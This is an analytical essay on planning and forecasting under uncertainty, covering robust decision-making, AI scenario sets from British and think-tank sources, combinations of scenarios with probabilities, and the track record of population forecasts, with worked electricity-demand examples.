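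This shows a drawback of withholding probabilities, but it doesn't mean the experts' probabilities were right. Anyone who calculates the probability of a given amount of warming has to weight the emissions scenarios. Treating all 40 as equally likely would give the most weight to the family with the most scenarios.

Grubler and Nakicenovic's argument about social choices is too broad. How many children to have is also a social choice, but the UN's statisticians found enough regularity in past fertility to produce reasonably calibrated intervals over a 20-year trial. Estimating probabilities from the past depends on having enough comparable cases. Fertility has fallen in many countries, but only one world has had to decide whether to stop burning fossil fuels. Forecasters can also use probabilities to express degrees of belief rather than frequencies.

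The argument for leaving out probabilities is stronger when the people asking for them also control the outcome. A government that wants to know the probability of high emissions is partly asking about its own future behaviour. It would learn more from a separate forecast for each policy it might adopt.

The IPCC could not avoid judging likelihood altogether either. It left disasters and extreme surprises out of the 40 scenarios, which is a rough judgement about what deserves attention. Climate researchers later argued over whether people had mistaken the highest emissions scenario for a likely one.

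### Choosing a plan without agreed odds

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues tried to get around the dispute in a 2004 essay on how to describe climate uncertainty to decision-makers. They criticised the usual "predict-then-act" approach, in which analysts first settle the probabilities and then choose the best policy for them. If experts can't agree on the probabilities, the analysis can't get past the first step, so Lempert and colleagues recommended methods that don't require agreement. Granger Morgan, another climate policy researcher, similarly called for strategies that are likely to be robust in an inherently uncertain world.

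The best-known method of this kind is robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, an American research organisation. It starts with plans rather than a forecast. Analysts list the possible plans and the uncertainties, define what would count as failure, and use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for the conditions the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

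To illustrate the steps, suppose a planner is choosing how much electricity to supply to data centres in 2030. A plan fails if demand exceeds supply by more than 50 TWh, or if supply exceeds demand by more than 150 TWh. Two plans build a fixed amount. A third, flexible plan builds 550 TWh and adds another 200 TWh in 2028 if demand is growing quickly, but the extra equipment could arrive late. The planner tests the plans against nine levels of demand, from 400 to 800 TWh in steps of 50, each with the equipment on time and late, which makes 18 futures.

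| Plan | Where it fails | Failures in 18 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Build 600 TWh | Demand is 400 TWh, or at least 700 TWh | 8 |
| Build 750 TWh | Demand is 550 TWh or less | 8 |
| Build 550 TWh, with 200 TWh more if needed | Demand is at least 650 TWh and the equipment is late | 4 |

The test is useful because it shows that the flexible plan fails only when high demand and late equipment coincide, which the planner can address by reserving the equipment early. The four failures out of 18 do not mean a 22% chance of failure, because the planner chose which futures to test.

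Suppose the reservation costs $1 billion and would prevent a shortage costing $10 billion. The reservation is worth buying if the chance of high demand with late equipment is above 10%. The planner still has to judge that chance, but only whether it is above 10%, and experts who disagree about the whole distribution may agree on that.

The method's weakness is that it can show a plan to be robust only in the futures that somebody tested. The highest published projection that EPRI collected was above 1,000 TWh, and every plan in the table would fail at that level. The planner also chose the limits of 50 and 150 TWh, and different limits could change which plan looks best.

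### How AI scenario sets are built

Britain's Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, both built their AI scenarios by morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertainties, combining their possible values and removing the combinations that don't make sense. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023 and published it in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five main scenarios with two endings each, and the centre stopped updating it in April 2025.

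For its first set of scenarios, the British office consulted more than 70 experts and selected five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The think tank started with 25 factors and kept nine. It removed those that mainly act through other factors, such as whether developers overcome a shortage of training text, and those that mainly follow from other factors, such as job losses.

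The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as factors are added. If each factor can take two values, five factors give 2⁵, or 32, combinations and nine give 512. Convergence Analysis describes one study whose five factors, with up to six values each, gave 486 combinations, and another whose 14 factors gave more than 15 million.

The study with 486 combinations examined its factors one at a time. Convergence Analysis warns that this can miss interactions between them. For example, someone might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive late, but prefer it early if making it safe turns out to be easy. The study with 15 million combinations surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce their forecasts to four clusters, so its scenarios are only as reliable as those forecasts.

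To check coherence, the Government Office for Science compared its first set of outcomes in pairs and reduced the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Centre for Future Generations checked its factors in pairs and threes. For example, it rejected any future in which the United States and China escalate their AI rivalry even though AI has not automated AI research. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It is also a prediction about politics, since governments might escalate over military uses or chip supplies without automated research.

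The think tank wrote its scenarios year by year and had 20 experts criticise the drafts. Its arms-race scenario originally ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the scenario now has both endings. The British office instead describes 2030 under a fixed set of headings and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI much more capable than in 2026.

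Policymakers can test a plan against each scenario by asking where it would fail. The British office left new UK government action out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own. A department could, for example, test a programme to retrain office workers. In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved and the economy creates many new jobs, so retraining could work well. In Transformation Economy, AI has similar abilities, but firms replace a large proportion of remote workers by 2030. Retraining would help much less, and the government might need to pay for income support. A forecast of AI capability alone would not distinguish between these two futures.

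The 2026 edition has six uncertainties because the office separated the effect on jobs from adoption. The office also rewrote every scenario and changed several scores.

| 2026 scenario | Closest scenario in the first set | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Firms find new uses for existing AI even though progress slows; adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | Capability falls from 3 to 1, so progress now slows |
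| Augmented Growth | None | New scenario with capable, mostly safe AI and an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | AI on a Knife Edge | Safety falls from 4 to 1; absorbs the old Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario |

Some of these changes correct the reasoning in the first set. The office raised the adoption score in Transformation Economy because mass job losses would require many more firms to use AI than the original score implied. The first set had already been through expert workshops and a coherence check, so those steps do not catch every inconsistency.

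### RAND's advice on forecasts of general AI

RAND researchers have applied this way of thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing surveys, prediction markets and models of when AGI might arrive, and contains no new forecasts. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

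They mainly recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, not to optimise around a single date. They compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. The planners look for situations that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle. But they have to drop the implausible ones, so a rough sense of the odds still affects which scenarios they prepare for.

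Sarma and colleagues do not reject forecasts altogether. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific predictions of when AGI will arrive as weak signals. Computing power is a continuous quantity with a past record that forecasts can be checked against, while the arrival of AGI is a one-off event.

They also advise governments to set triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help or automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. But they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and then argue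 about what it means once AI crosses it.

A trigger for reassessment avoids committing a government to the wrong response, but it makes it easier to do nothing, because officials can reassess and then continue as before. A trigger would have more force if it specified who must review which decision, and by when.

The researchers match the timing of action to the type of policy. Security measures should take effect when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before its release. Governments can adjust policies for workers in response to observed changes in jobs and wages, but they have to prepare in advance because new benefit systems take years to set up. If AGI arrives within a few years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of this preparation would come too late.

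Finally, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how actions change the odds. A minister who hears, correctly, that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a proposed law would reduce that chance to 5% or have no effect on it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome because people believe it, as Sarma and colleagues illustrate with Moore's Law. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was growing at a regular rate, and the semiconductor industry later used that rate in its planning. Moore called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Optimistic AI forecasts can similarly attract money and talent that speed up progress, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment.

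Forecasters can sometimes allow for this effect. Suppose data centres would use 500 TWh if nobody published a forecast, but each terawatt-hour in the forecast leads utilities to build capacity that attracts another 0.2 TWh of demand. A forecast of 500 TWh would be too low, because it would raise demand to 600 TWh. A forecast of 625 TWh would be right, because 500 + 0.2 × 625 = 625. The forecaster can calculate this figure only by knowing how strongly utilities respond to forecasts.

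Sometimes no single published probability can be correct, because the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an accident has an 80% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if the published forecast is at least 50%. A forecast of 50% or more lowers the chance to 10%, and a lower forecast leaves it at 80%. The forecaster can instead publish both probabilities and say which action each depends on.

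This problem also makes it harder to judge forecasters afterwards. If a warning leads to action that prevents the accident, the warning will look like a false alarm.

Scenarios can also influence decisions in harmful ways. A vivid account of an AI arms race could encourage governments to start one. The Government Office for Science wants its five futures to become a shared baseline across the British government, which should make departments' plans easier to compare. But if every department tests its plans against the same five futures, they may all be unprepared for a future that the five leave out.

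### Arbitrary futures, weak tests and no budget

Critics of scenarios complain that the choice of futures is arbitrary. The Centre for Future Generations says it left out a plausible future in which developers release powerful AI models for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought this future unlikely. That choice is reasonable for stress tests, but a reader who took the scenarios as a picture of what might happen would get too pessimistic a view of open models.

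The think tank's figures for training compute raise a similar problem. The compute used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario, Plateau, and 3.5-fold in the fastest, Take-off. Growth then slows in every scenario, apart from a few exceptional years, because the authors expect shortages of power, chips and data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so even the fastest scenario starts below the recent trend. The authors may be right that growth will slow, but a planner who wanted to test what happens if it doesn't would have to add another scenario.

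The authors say that these figures describe their stories and that the differences between scenarios matter more than any single number. The same caution applies to the British office's scores. The office gives Slow Burn 3 out of 5 for access to AI in the scenario itself, but 2 in the annex that explains the changes.

It is also hard to show that a set of scenarios was wrong. The Government Office for Science says the real future will combine elements of all five of its scenarios and could move from one to another, so almost any outcome will resemble some part of the set. One possible test is whether the outcome falls outside the set. The office describes adoption in its Slow Burn scenario as the lowest plausible level for 2030, so lower adoption would count against the set.

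Even that test requires clearer definitions. In Slow Burn, only "a small proportion" of firms have successfully integrated AI by 2030. The office reports that around one in four British firms already used AI in 2026, but it doesn't say how many of them had integrated it successfully. Two people could read the same 2030 survey and disagree about whether the scenario had come true. Numerical thresholds would fix this without requiring probabilities.

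The hardest problem in planning with scenarios is deciding how much to spend on each future. Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful in all of them, such as government expertise in testing AI systems. But they acknowledge that fear of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, and that money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. A government may know that a measure helps in every future and still not know whether to spend £10 million or £1 billion on it. Convergence Analysis also accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must decide which scenarios are more likely.

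If planners don't weigh the scenarios themselves, the way the scenarios are grouped may determine their decisions. Suppose a British department divides £100 million equally among the five futures. Take-Off gets £20 million, and the two futures in which AI progress slows get £40 million between them. But the office also groups its futures into three paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. If the department splits the money equally among the paths, Take-Off gets about £33 million, and the two slow-progress futures share the same amount. Neither split is based on evidence about how fast AI will advance.

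## Proposals that combine scenarios and probabilities

A scenario can show a planner what would cause high electricity demand, and a probability shows how likely that demand is, so a forecaster can try to provide both. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, reject high and low variants as a compromise. They prefer either scenarios without probabilities, for testing assumptions, or fully probabilistic projections. Forecasters have tried at least four ways to get the advantages of both scenarios and probabilities.

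### Calibrated scenarios

The easiest way to combine scenarios and probabilities is to keep the high, medium and low variants but choose their inputs so that the results match a probability interval. *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Goldstein, 2004) tested this on the US female population, starting from 1990. It compared the variants with a full simulation that used Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar's models of fertility and mortality.

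He first had to decide how high "high fertility" should be. Because a high variant keeps fertility high every year, he used the 95% interval for average fertility since the start of the forecast, which is narrower than the interval for a single year:

average(t) = [X(1) + X(2) + … + X(t)] / t,

where X(t) is fertility in year t. The width of this interval barely changes between year 20 and year 80, so the same high and low levels work for most of the forecast. For life expectancy, the ordinary 95% interval gave reasonable results.

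Goldstein then combined high fertility with long lives in a "large" variant, and low fertility with short lives in a "small" one. The range for total population almost exactly matched the 95% interval from the simulation. This was partly luck. Combining the extremes makes the range for the total too wide, but the smooth fertility paths make the ranges for the separate age groups slightly too narrow, and the two errors offset each other.

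Ratios between age groups need another step. Goldstein's variants give these numbers for 2040:

| Age group | Small (millions) | Medium (millions) | Large (millions) | Standard deviation as a share of the medium value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 18.4 | 36.7 | 62.5 | 0.30 |
| 20–64 | 64.2 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 0.10 |
| 65 and over | 27.9 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 0.07 |

The last column is the gap between large and small, divided by four times the medium value, because a 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide. Dividing the old by the working-age population within each variant gives a ratio between 0.39 and 0.43, which is far too narrow. Goldstein instead calculates the proportional uncertainty in the ratio, c, from the uncertainty in the two groups:

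c² = c₁² + c₂² − 2ρ × c₁ × c₂.

Here ρ is the correlation between the groups. In the simulation it was close to zero for most of the forecast, because deaths determine the number of old people and births determine most of the uncertainty about workers. With ρ = 0, c is √(0.07² + 0.10²), or 0.12. The medium ratio is 0.41, so the 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.51, five times as wide as the range from the variants.

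No single set of inputs can get every range right without such a correction. If the inputs give the right range for each of two independent quantities, the range for their sum will be too wide, as with stacked limits. If the high scenario raises both quantities by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, so no choice of inputs can give the right range for the difference. Similarly, if the high scenario in a data centre forecast combines many chips with high power use per chip, and the range for total electricity is right, the range for the number of chips will probably be too narrow.

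Goldstein's method also assumes that fertility and mortality vary independently and that few people die young. It works best for the first 50 or 60 years and only for broad age groups. It can't handle totals that build up over time, such as the balance of a pension fund.

The main limitation is that the forecaster needs something to calibrate the scenarios to. A forecaster with a good simulation could simply publish its intervals. Otherwise, the forecaster has to ask experts for a range or measure the errors in old forecasts, and the probabilities are no better than those sources. Goldstein points out that an agency can also use his correction without stating any probability. Its ranges for population and for the dependency ratios would then cover roughly the same share of futures. That would fix the inconsistency between variants, but users still wouldn't know how likely the outcome is to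 fall within the ranges.

### Sorting simulated futures

A forecaster who does have a simulation can produce scenarios by sorting its results. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2003) started with 2,000 simulated paths for world population. It calculated average fertility and life expectancy on each path from 2000 to 2050, and divided the paths into thirds on each measure. Low fertility meant fewer than 1.6 children per woman, and high meant more than 1.8. It then reported the median and 80% interval for each of the nine combinations.

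With life expectancy in the middle third, low fertility gives a median world population of 7.7 billion in 2050, with an 80% interval of 7.0 to 8.3 billion. High fertility gives a median of 10.0 billion, with an interval of 9.0 to 10.9 billion, which doesn't overlap the first. Life expectancy has a smaller effect. With medium fertility, going from the lowest third of life expectancy to the highest raises the median from 8.3 to 9.2 billion.

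These groups work like scenarios, because a user can see what happens if fertility is low. They also have probabilities, since a third of the paths are in each fertility group. Adding the groups back together gives the original forecast:

P(outcome) = the sum, over all groups, of P(group) × P(outcome if in that group).

Sanderson and colleagues used the same technique to estimate how much a government could learn by waiting. They split the paths by whether world population in 2010 was above or below the median, then compared the two groups' forecasts for 2100.

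| | All paths, as seen in 2000 | Below the median in 2010 | Above the median in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median population in 2100 | 8.4 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Chance of more than 12 billion | 10.6% | 3.6% | 17.5% |

Ten years of waiting would therefore move the median by 0.8 or 0.9 billion, but the 80% interval for 2100, as a share of the median, would shrink by only 6 to 8%. This understates the value of waiting, because a real forecaster in 2010 would know more than whether the population was in the upper or lower half of the forecast. The power planner could similarly sort simulated paths by data-centre demand in 2027 to see how much the forecast for 2030 would change.

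In a paper in Lutz and Goldstein's collection, Brian O'Neill applied sorting to the IPCC's emissions scenarios. For each family of scenarios, he picked out the simulated population paths that matched its assumptions about births, deaths and migration. He thought experts could judge the odds within a given type of future more reliably than the odds of that future happening. For example, it should be easier to put a range on economic growth if we assume that trade barriers are coming down.

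In the family with high fertility and high mortality, the 95% interval for world population in 2100 was 7 to 15 billion. The IPCC had used a single figure of 15 billion, the top of that range. Part of the gap arose because demographers had lowered their forecasts since the IPCC chose its figure. O'Neill's result shows how much uncertainty a single figure can leave out, even within a scenario. However, only 32 of his 1,000 paths met all the conditions, so the outer 5% of the distribution consisted of one or two paths. Each extra condition makes a scenario more specific but leaves fewer paths for estimating its odds.

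### Simulation inside scenarios

A forecaster can also write the scenarios first and run a separate simulation within each one. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measured from the feed* to estimate the environmental impact of text-to-video services. They wrote three scenarios for how many videos people will generate up to 2030 and how long and sharp the videos will be, then ran 10,000 simulations for each scenario. Each run drew values for inputs such as the number of videos in 2026, the energy needed to train a model, data centre overheads and carbon emissions per unit of electricity.

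| Scenario | Videos in 2030 compared with 2026 | Length and resolution | Median electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage stagnation | The same | Unchanged | 0.4 TWh |
| Reference | 12.8 times as many | Both increase | 54 TWh |
| Mass adoption | 60 times as many | Both increase | 250 TWh |

In 2026, these services use a median of 0.72 TWh, with a 90% interval of 0.48 to 1.16 TWh. The top of that interval is only 2.4 times the bottom, while the highest scenario for 2030 is more than 500 times the lowest. The choice of scenario therefore affects electricity use far more than the random draws do. The 250 TWh in Mass adoption would be about a quarter of the electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2030 under the IEA's Base Case. The random draws matter more for greenhouse gas emissions than for electricity, because grids differ so much. The 90% interval for emissions in 2026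 runs from 24,000 to 409,000 tonnes.

This design separates what people might choose from what researchers don't know, but a reader could easily take the intervals to cover more uncertainty than they do. They leave out all uncertainty about growth in demand, which the scenarios fix, and uncertainty about how quickly software becomes more efficient. In separate runs of the Reference scenario, Coignion and colleagues found that emissions in 2030 would be 13.7 million tonnes with no improvement in software efficiency and 3.4 million with 30% improvement a year.

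An even larger omission is the energy needed to generate one video. Coignion and colleagues set this by matching their model to a published estimate for a single commercial system, Seedance 1.5, and then kept it fixed. The same source's estimates for six other systems range from less than a third of Seedance's energy to almost five times as much. Generating videos accounts for about two-thirds of the electricity in 2026. Total use would be roughly 0.4 TWh if the most efficient of the seven systems were typical, and about 2.5 TWh if the least efficient were. Both figures are outside the 90% interval, so the interval greatly understates the uncertainty about 2026. Coignion and colleagues list this problem among the threats to their results, and describe the 2030 levels in the two growth scenarios as the least supported numbers in the paper.

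The scenarios also leave gaps between them. Suppose the number of videos grows 12.8-fold, as in the Reference scenario, but their length and resolution stay the same. The study's figures imply 2030 emissions of around 500,000 tonnes. That is almost seven times the median in Usage stagnation, but far below the Reference scenario's fifth percentile of 1.7 million tonnes. More random draws won't fill this gap, because every draw uses one of the three demand paths.

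### Scenarios with forecast questions attached

Forecasters can instead attach probabilities to events that would lead towards one scenario or another. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, tried this at their 2023 AI Pathways workshop. Aldred (2023) describes the method in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*.

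The organisers first described four possible states of the world in 2030, chosen to differ in how suddenly AI advances, whether one system or many end up ahead, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

- In The Pause Perdures, society decides to stop at AI not much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and enforces the limit.
- In Gatekeeper, an international organisation controls the only superintelligent system and prevents rivals.
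- In Accelerando, Diminuendo, people hand more and more decisions to competing AI systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
- In Crash on Takeoff, a company secretly uses AI to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Experts then listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each state, along with policies that might affect them. The organisers turned these into forecasting questions, either about how likely a policy was if a certain event happened or about how likely an event was with and without a policy. About 20 people took part over two days, but only five or six answered each question on average. Aldred warns against treating the results as authoritative.

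| Question | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| US limits on training compute by 2025, after a moderate AI catastrophe | 30% |
| The same limits without such a catastrophe | 10% |
| AI agents improving their own software, if the US does not restrict automated access to language models | 90% |
| The same self-improvement, if the US does restrict access | 67% |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
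| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% |
| A US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% |

Some of these events can already be checked. The United States did not limit training compute by 2025. Developers have released models with freely downloadable weights that match GPT-4, so the 45% event has happened unless "open source" requires more than that. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Whether the reporting event happened depends on whether the requirement had to be in force at the deadline. A few results like these provide almost no evidence about the forecasters' calibration.

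Writing the forecasts down does let readers check whether they are consistent. Participants also gave a 15% chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027. If the chance of a moderate catastrophe before 2025 was 25%, the forecasts in the table imply a 15% chance of limits by 2025 (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10%), which would leave no chance of new limits in the next two years. Above 25%, the forecasts contradict each other, assuming the questions were about the same kind of limit. Participants thought a moderate catastrophe by 2030 was 80% likely, so a 25% chance before 2025 would not have been an extreme estimate.

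The workshop did not assign probabilities to the four states themselves. The Foresight Institute later used a similar design, with two futures for 2035 and Metaculus questions about their milestones. Such questions can help show which future the world is moving towards, but only if each milestone is more likely in one future than in the other.

### Conditions, causes and weights

All four designs depend on conditions that someone can observe, preferably before a decision. Sanderson and colleagues' fertility groups use an average over 50 years, so nobody can be certain which group the world is in until near the end of that period. Their split by population in 2010 is more practical. The AI workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that leads a senior official from one of five major powers to express public concern. This condition is observable but easy to meet, which may help explain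 the 80% forecast. A forecast that depends on a condition can't be scored if the condition never occurs.

A conditional forecast doesn't measure the effect of a policy, even when the condition is clear. Suppose an AI boom and a slump are equally likely, and regulators can limit new grid connections for data centres.

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of demand above 750 TWh without a limit | 80% | 20% |
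| Chance of demand above 750 TWh with a limit | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that regulators impose a limit | 90% | 10% |

The limit reduces the chance of very high demand whether or not there is a boom. But regulators mostly impose it during booms, so a well-informed forecaster would give a 55% chance of very high demand if there is a limit (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%) and 26% if there isn't (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%). A planner who compared those two numbers would wrongly conclude that limiting connections raises demand.

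The workshop's forecasts on self-improving AI have the same weakness. Aldred takes the drop from 90% to 67% as a sign that restricting access could have a large effect. But some of the drop may arise because a government willing to pass the restriction would probably be cautious about AI in other ways too. The forecasters could have reduced this problem by asking about the same circumstances, such as a boom, with and without the policy. Coignion and colleagues avoid it within their model because they set the number of videos themselves instead of selecting runs in which it happened to be high, though their comparison still depends on how accurate the model is.

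Choosing weights for the scenarios is the hardest problem, because it reopens the dispute that the combination was meant to avoid. Suppose someone wants the chance that AI video will use more than 54 TWh in 2030, the median in the Reference scenario. The chance is close to zero in Usage stagnation, 50% in Reference and close to 100% in Mass adoption. Equal weights give an overall chance of 50%, while weights of 60%, 35% and 5% give about 23%. The 10,000 draws don't help to choose between these weights, and Coignion and colleagues don't propose any.

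Sorting simulated paths by scenario gives each scenario a weight, based on the number of paths in its group. That weight comes from the model's assumptions, so anyone who rejects the assumptions will reject the weight too. O'Neill found 32 paths that matched the IPCC family with high fertility and mortality, 14 for the family with medium values and seven for the other two, which share one population projection. Taken literally, these counts make the first family's population assumptions more than twice as likely as the second's. O'Neill puts little trust in this comparison, because the counts depend heavily on how strongly the simulation links birth rates in different regions, and there is little evidence about that.

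The planner doesn't always need the scenario weights. If the condition is the planner's own choice, such as whether to limit connections, a separate distribution for each option is enough, as long as each distribution describes that option's effect. The same is true if the planner can wait to see which condition holds before committing money. For power plants and transmission lines, the planner usually has to commit before knowing how fast AI demand will grow, so someone has to judge the odds of each scenario.

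## How often population outcomes fell inside the published ranges

Population forecasters have published ranges for more than 60 years, so many of their forecasts are old enough to check. The UN's high and low variants have the longest record. Probabilistic forecasts have a record of about 25 years, mostly from Europe.

### The record of the UN's variants

The National Research Council compared nine sets of UN projections published since 1960 with the actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The range between the high and low variants contained the world's population in 70% of cases. Coverage was about 50% for projections 5 or 10 years ahead, but close to 100% for projections 15 years or more ahead. The ranges for the seven world regions contained the outcome less than 20% of the time at 5 years, rising to 40% at 20 years or more.

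World coverage was higher partly because regional errors offset each other. If more people than expected move from Latin America to Northern America, both regional forecasts will be wrong, but the world total won't change.

The variants did no better for individual countries. In 1995 the UN projected the 2005 populations of 212 countries, and only about 20% of the outcomes fell between the low and high variants. Wrong growth rates seem to have caused more of the error than wrong starting populations. To contain 95% of the outcomes, the ranges would have had to extend from about 10% below the medium projection to 11% above it for countries with around a billion people, and from 31% below to 45% above for countries with around 100,000.

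The 70% figure for the world rests on few independent tests, because the same outcome, such as the world's population in 1995, counts once for every earlier set of projections that included that year. The ranges also had no stated probability to compare the figure with. But a user who took the regional variants as the limits of what was likely would have been wrong most of the time.

### Why coverage improved with time

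Although forecasts are less accurate further into the future, outcomes fell inside the ranges more often at those distances because the ranges widened faster than the errors grew.

All the variants start from the same population, so the range has no width at first and widens steadily as the different birth rates take effect. But errors in forecast fertility are already substantial at the start. The National Research Council reported that past UN and World Bank forecasts missed a country's fertility rate by an average of 0.34 children per woman in the starting period, 0.57 after 10 years and 0.80 after 25. Birth rates also fluctuate from year to year, which can push the population outside a narrow early range even if the forecast gets the long-term trend right.

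Suppose the high and low variants move away from the medium projection by 0.2% of the population each year. The starting population has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5%, and growth in each year adds an independent error of 0.5%. After n years, the standard deviation of the total error is √(1.5² + n × 0.5²) percent. If the errors are normally distributed, coverage more than doubles between year 5 and year 20:

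| Years ahead | Range on each side of the medium projection | Standard deviation of the error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1.9% | 41% |
| 10 | 2% | 2.2% | 64% |
| 20 | 4% | 2.7% | 86% |

In this example, the range would have 98% coverage after 40 years, making it wider than most planners need. Statistics Norway's variants may have this problem. They run from 5.18 to 7.09 million people in 2060. *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?* gives a probabilistic forecast with the same middle value and an 80% interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million. If that forecast is right and its distribution is roughly normal, the official range has about a 95% chance of containing the outcome. The official range is wider because its variants keep every rate high, or every rate low, for the whole period.

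Nobody will know until 2060 which range was better, and earlier probabilistic forecasts for Norway turned out to be too narrow.

### Testing the UN's probabilistic method

The main test of the UN's method used data up to 1990 to predict the next 20 years for 159 countries (Raftery, Li and colleagues, 2012, *Bayesian probabilistic population projections for all countries*). The 80% and 95% intervals contained close to 80% and 95% of the outcomes, according to Keilman (2020, *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*).

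This is much better than the variants' record, but the UN published its variants before the outcomes were known. Raftery and colleagues fitted their model without the later data, though they designed it after seeing how fertility had changed in those years.

Keilman also repeats an objection from the statisticians Juha Alho and Bruce Spencer that the countries are not independent tests. If fertility falls unexpectedly across Africa, the forecasts for many of its 56 countries will be wrong in the same direction. A researcher who counts them as 56 separate results will put too much trust in the observed coverage.

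Fosdick and Raftery (2014), in *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations*, checked regional fertility forecasts against 88 outcomes, covering 22 regions over four five-year periods. When they treated the countries' errors as independent, the 80% intervals contained only 68% of the outcomes, even though the intervals for individual countries had roughly the right coverage.

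The problem is that independent errors mostly cancel in a regional average, but related errors don't. Suppose a region has n countries of equal size, each with an error of standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of the error in the regional average is

s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r].

With ten countries and no correlation, the standard deviation is 0.32s. Fosdick and Raftery estimated a correlation of 0.20 for two countries in the same region that don't share a border or a common colonial history, if both have fewer than five children per woman. Using 0.20 for every pair raises the standard deviation to 0.53s. An 80% interval that ignores the correlation would then contain only about 56% of outcomes.

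Adding correlations to the model raised the coverage of the 80% intervals from 68% to 75%, so six more of the 88 outcomes fell inside them. Coverage of the 95% intervals rose from 89% to 94%. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of adding correlations, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which included the test period.

### Scoring an interval

Coverage is a poor way to compare two forecasters, because anyone can increase it by publishing wider ranges. Statisticians therefore use scores that also take account of width. The interval score for a forecast with lower limit l, upper limit u and outcome y is

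(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside the interval).

Here α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside the interval, and a lower score is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten units to the score.

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 60 to 64 million for a country's population and another gives 56 to 68 million. If the population turns out to be 63 million, the first forecaster scores 4 and the second scores 12. If it turns out to be 65 million, the first scores 4 + 10 × 1, or 14, and the second still scores 12. The narrow interval therefore scores better only if it contains the outcome or misses it by less than 0.8 million.

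The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they believe. Raising the upper limit of an 80% interval by a small amount always adds that amount to the score, but subtracts ten times as much if the outcome is above the limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score until the chance of an outcome above it falls to one in ten. The same is true of lowering the lower limit, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest 80% interval.

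A range between high and low variants can't receive an interval score, because it has no α. Someone could choose one afterwards, but the score would depend on the choice. A miss adds ten times its size to the score if the range is treated as an 80% interval, and 40 times its size if it is treated as a 95% interval.

### France, the Netherlands and Norway

Keilman applied the interval score and several other scores to forecasts published before the outcomes were known. He believed he was the first to do this for probabilistic population forecasts. Three of the forecasts came from the Uncertain Population of Europe (UPE) project, which ran 3,000 simulations for each of 18 countries, covering 2003 to 2050. He compared them with an official Dutch forecast from 2000 and a forecast for Norway that started in 1996.

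To compare countries of different sizes, Keilman divided each interval score by the expected population. These are the scores for total population 15 years ahead:

| Forecast | Type of interval | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, starting in 1996 | 80% | 0.231 |
| Norway, UPE | 80% | 0.513 |
| Netherlands, official | 67% | 0.049 |
| Netherlands, UPE | 80% | 0.053 |
| France, UPE, with a corrected starting population | 80% | 0.069 |

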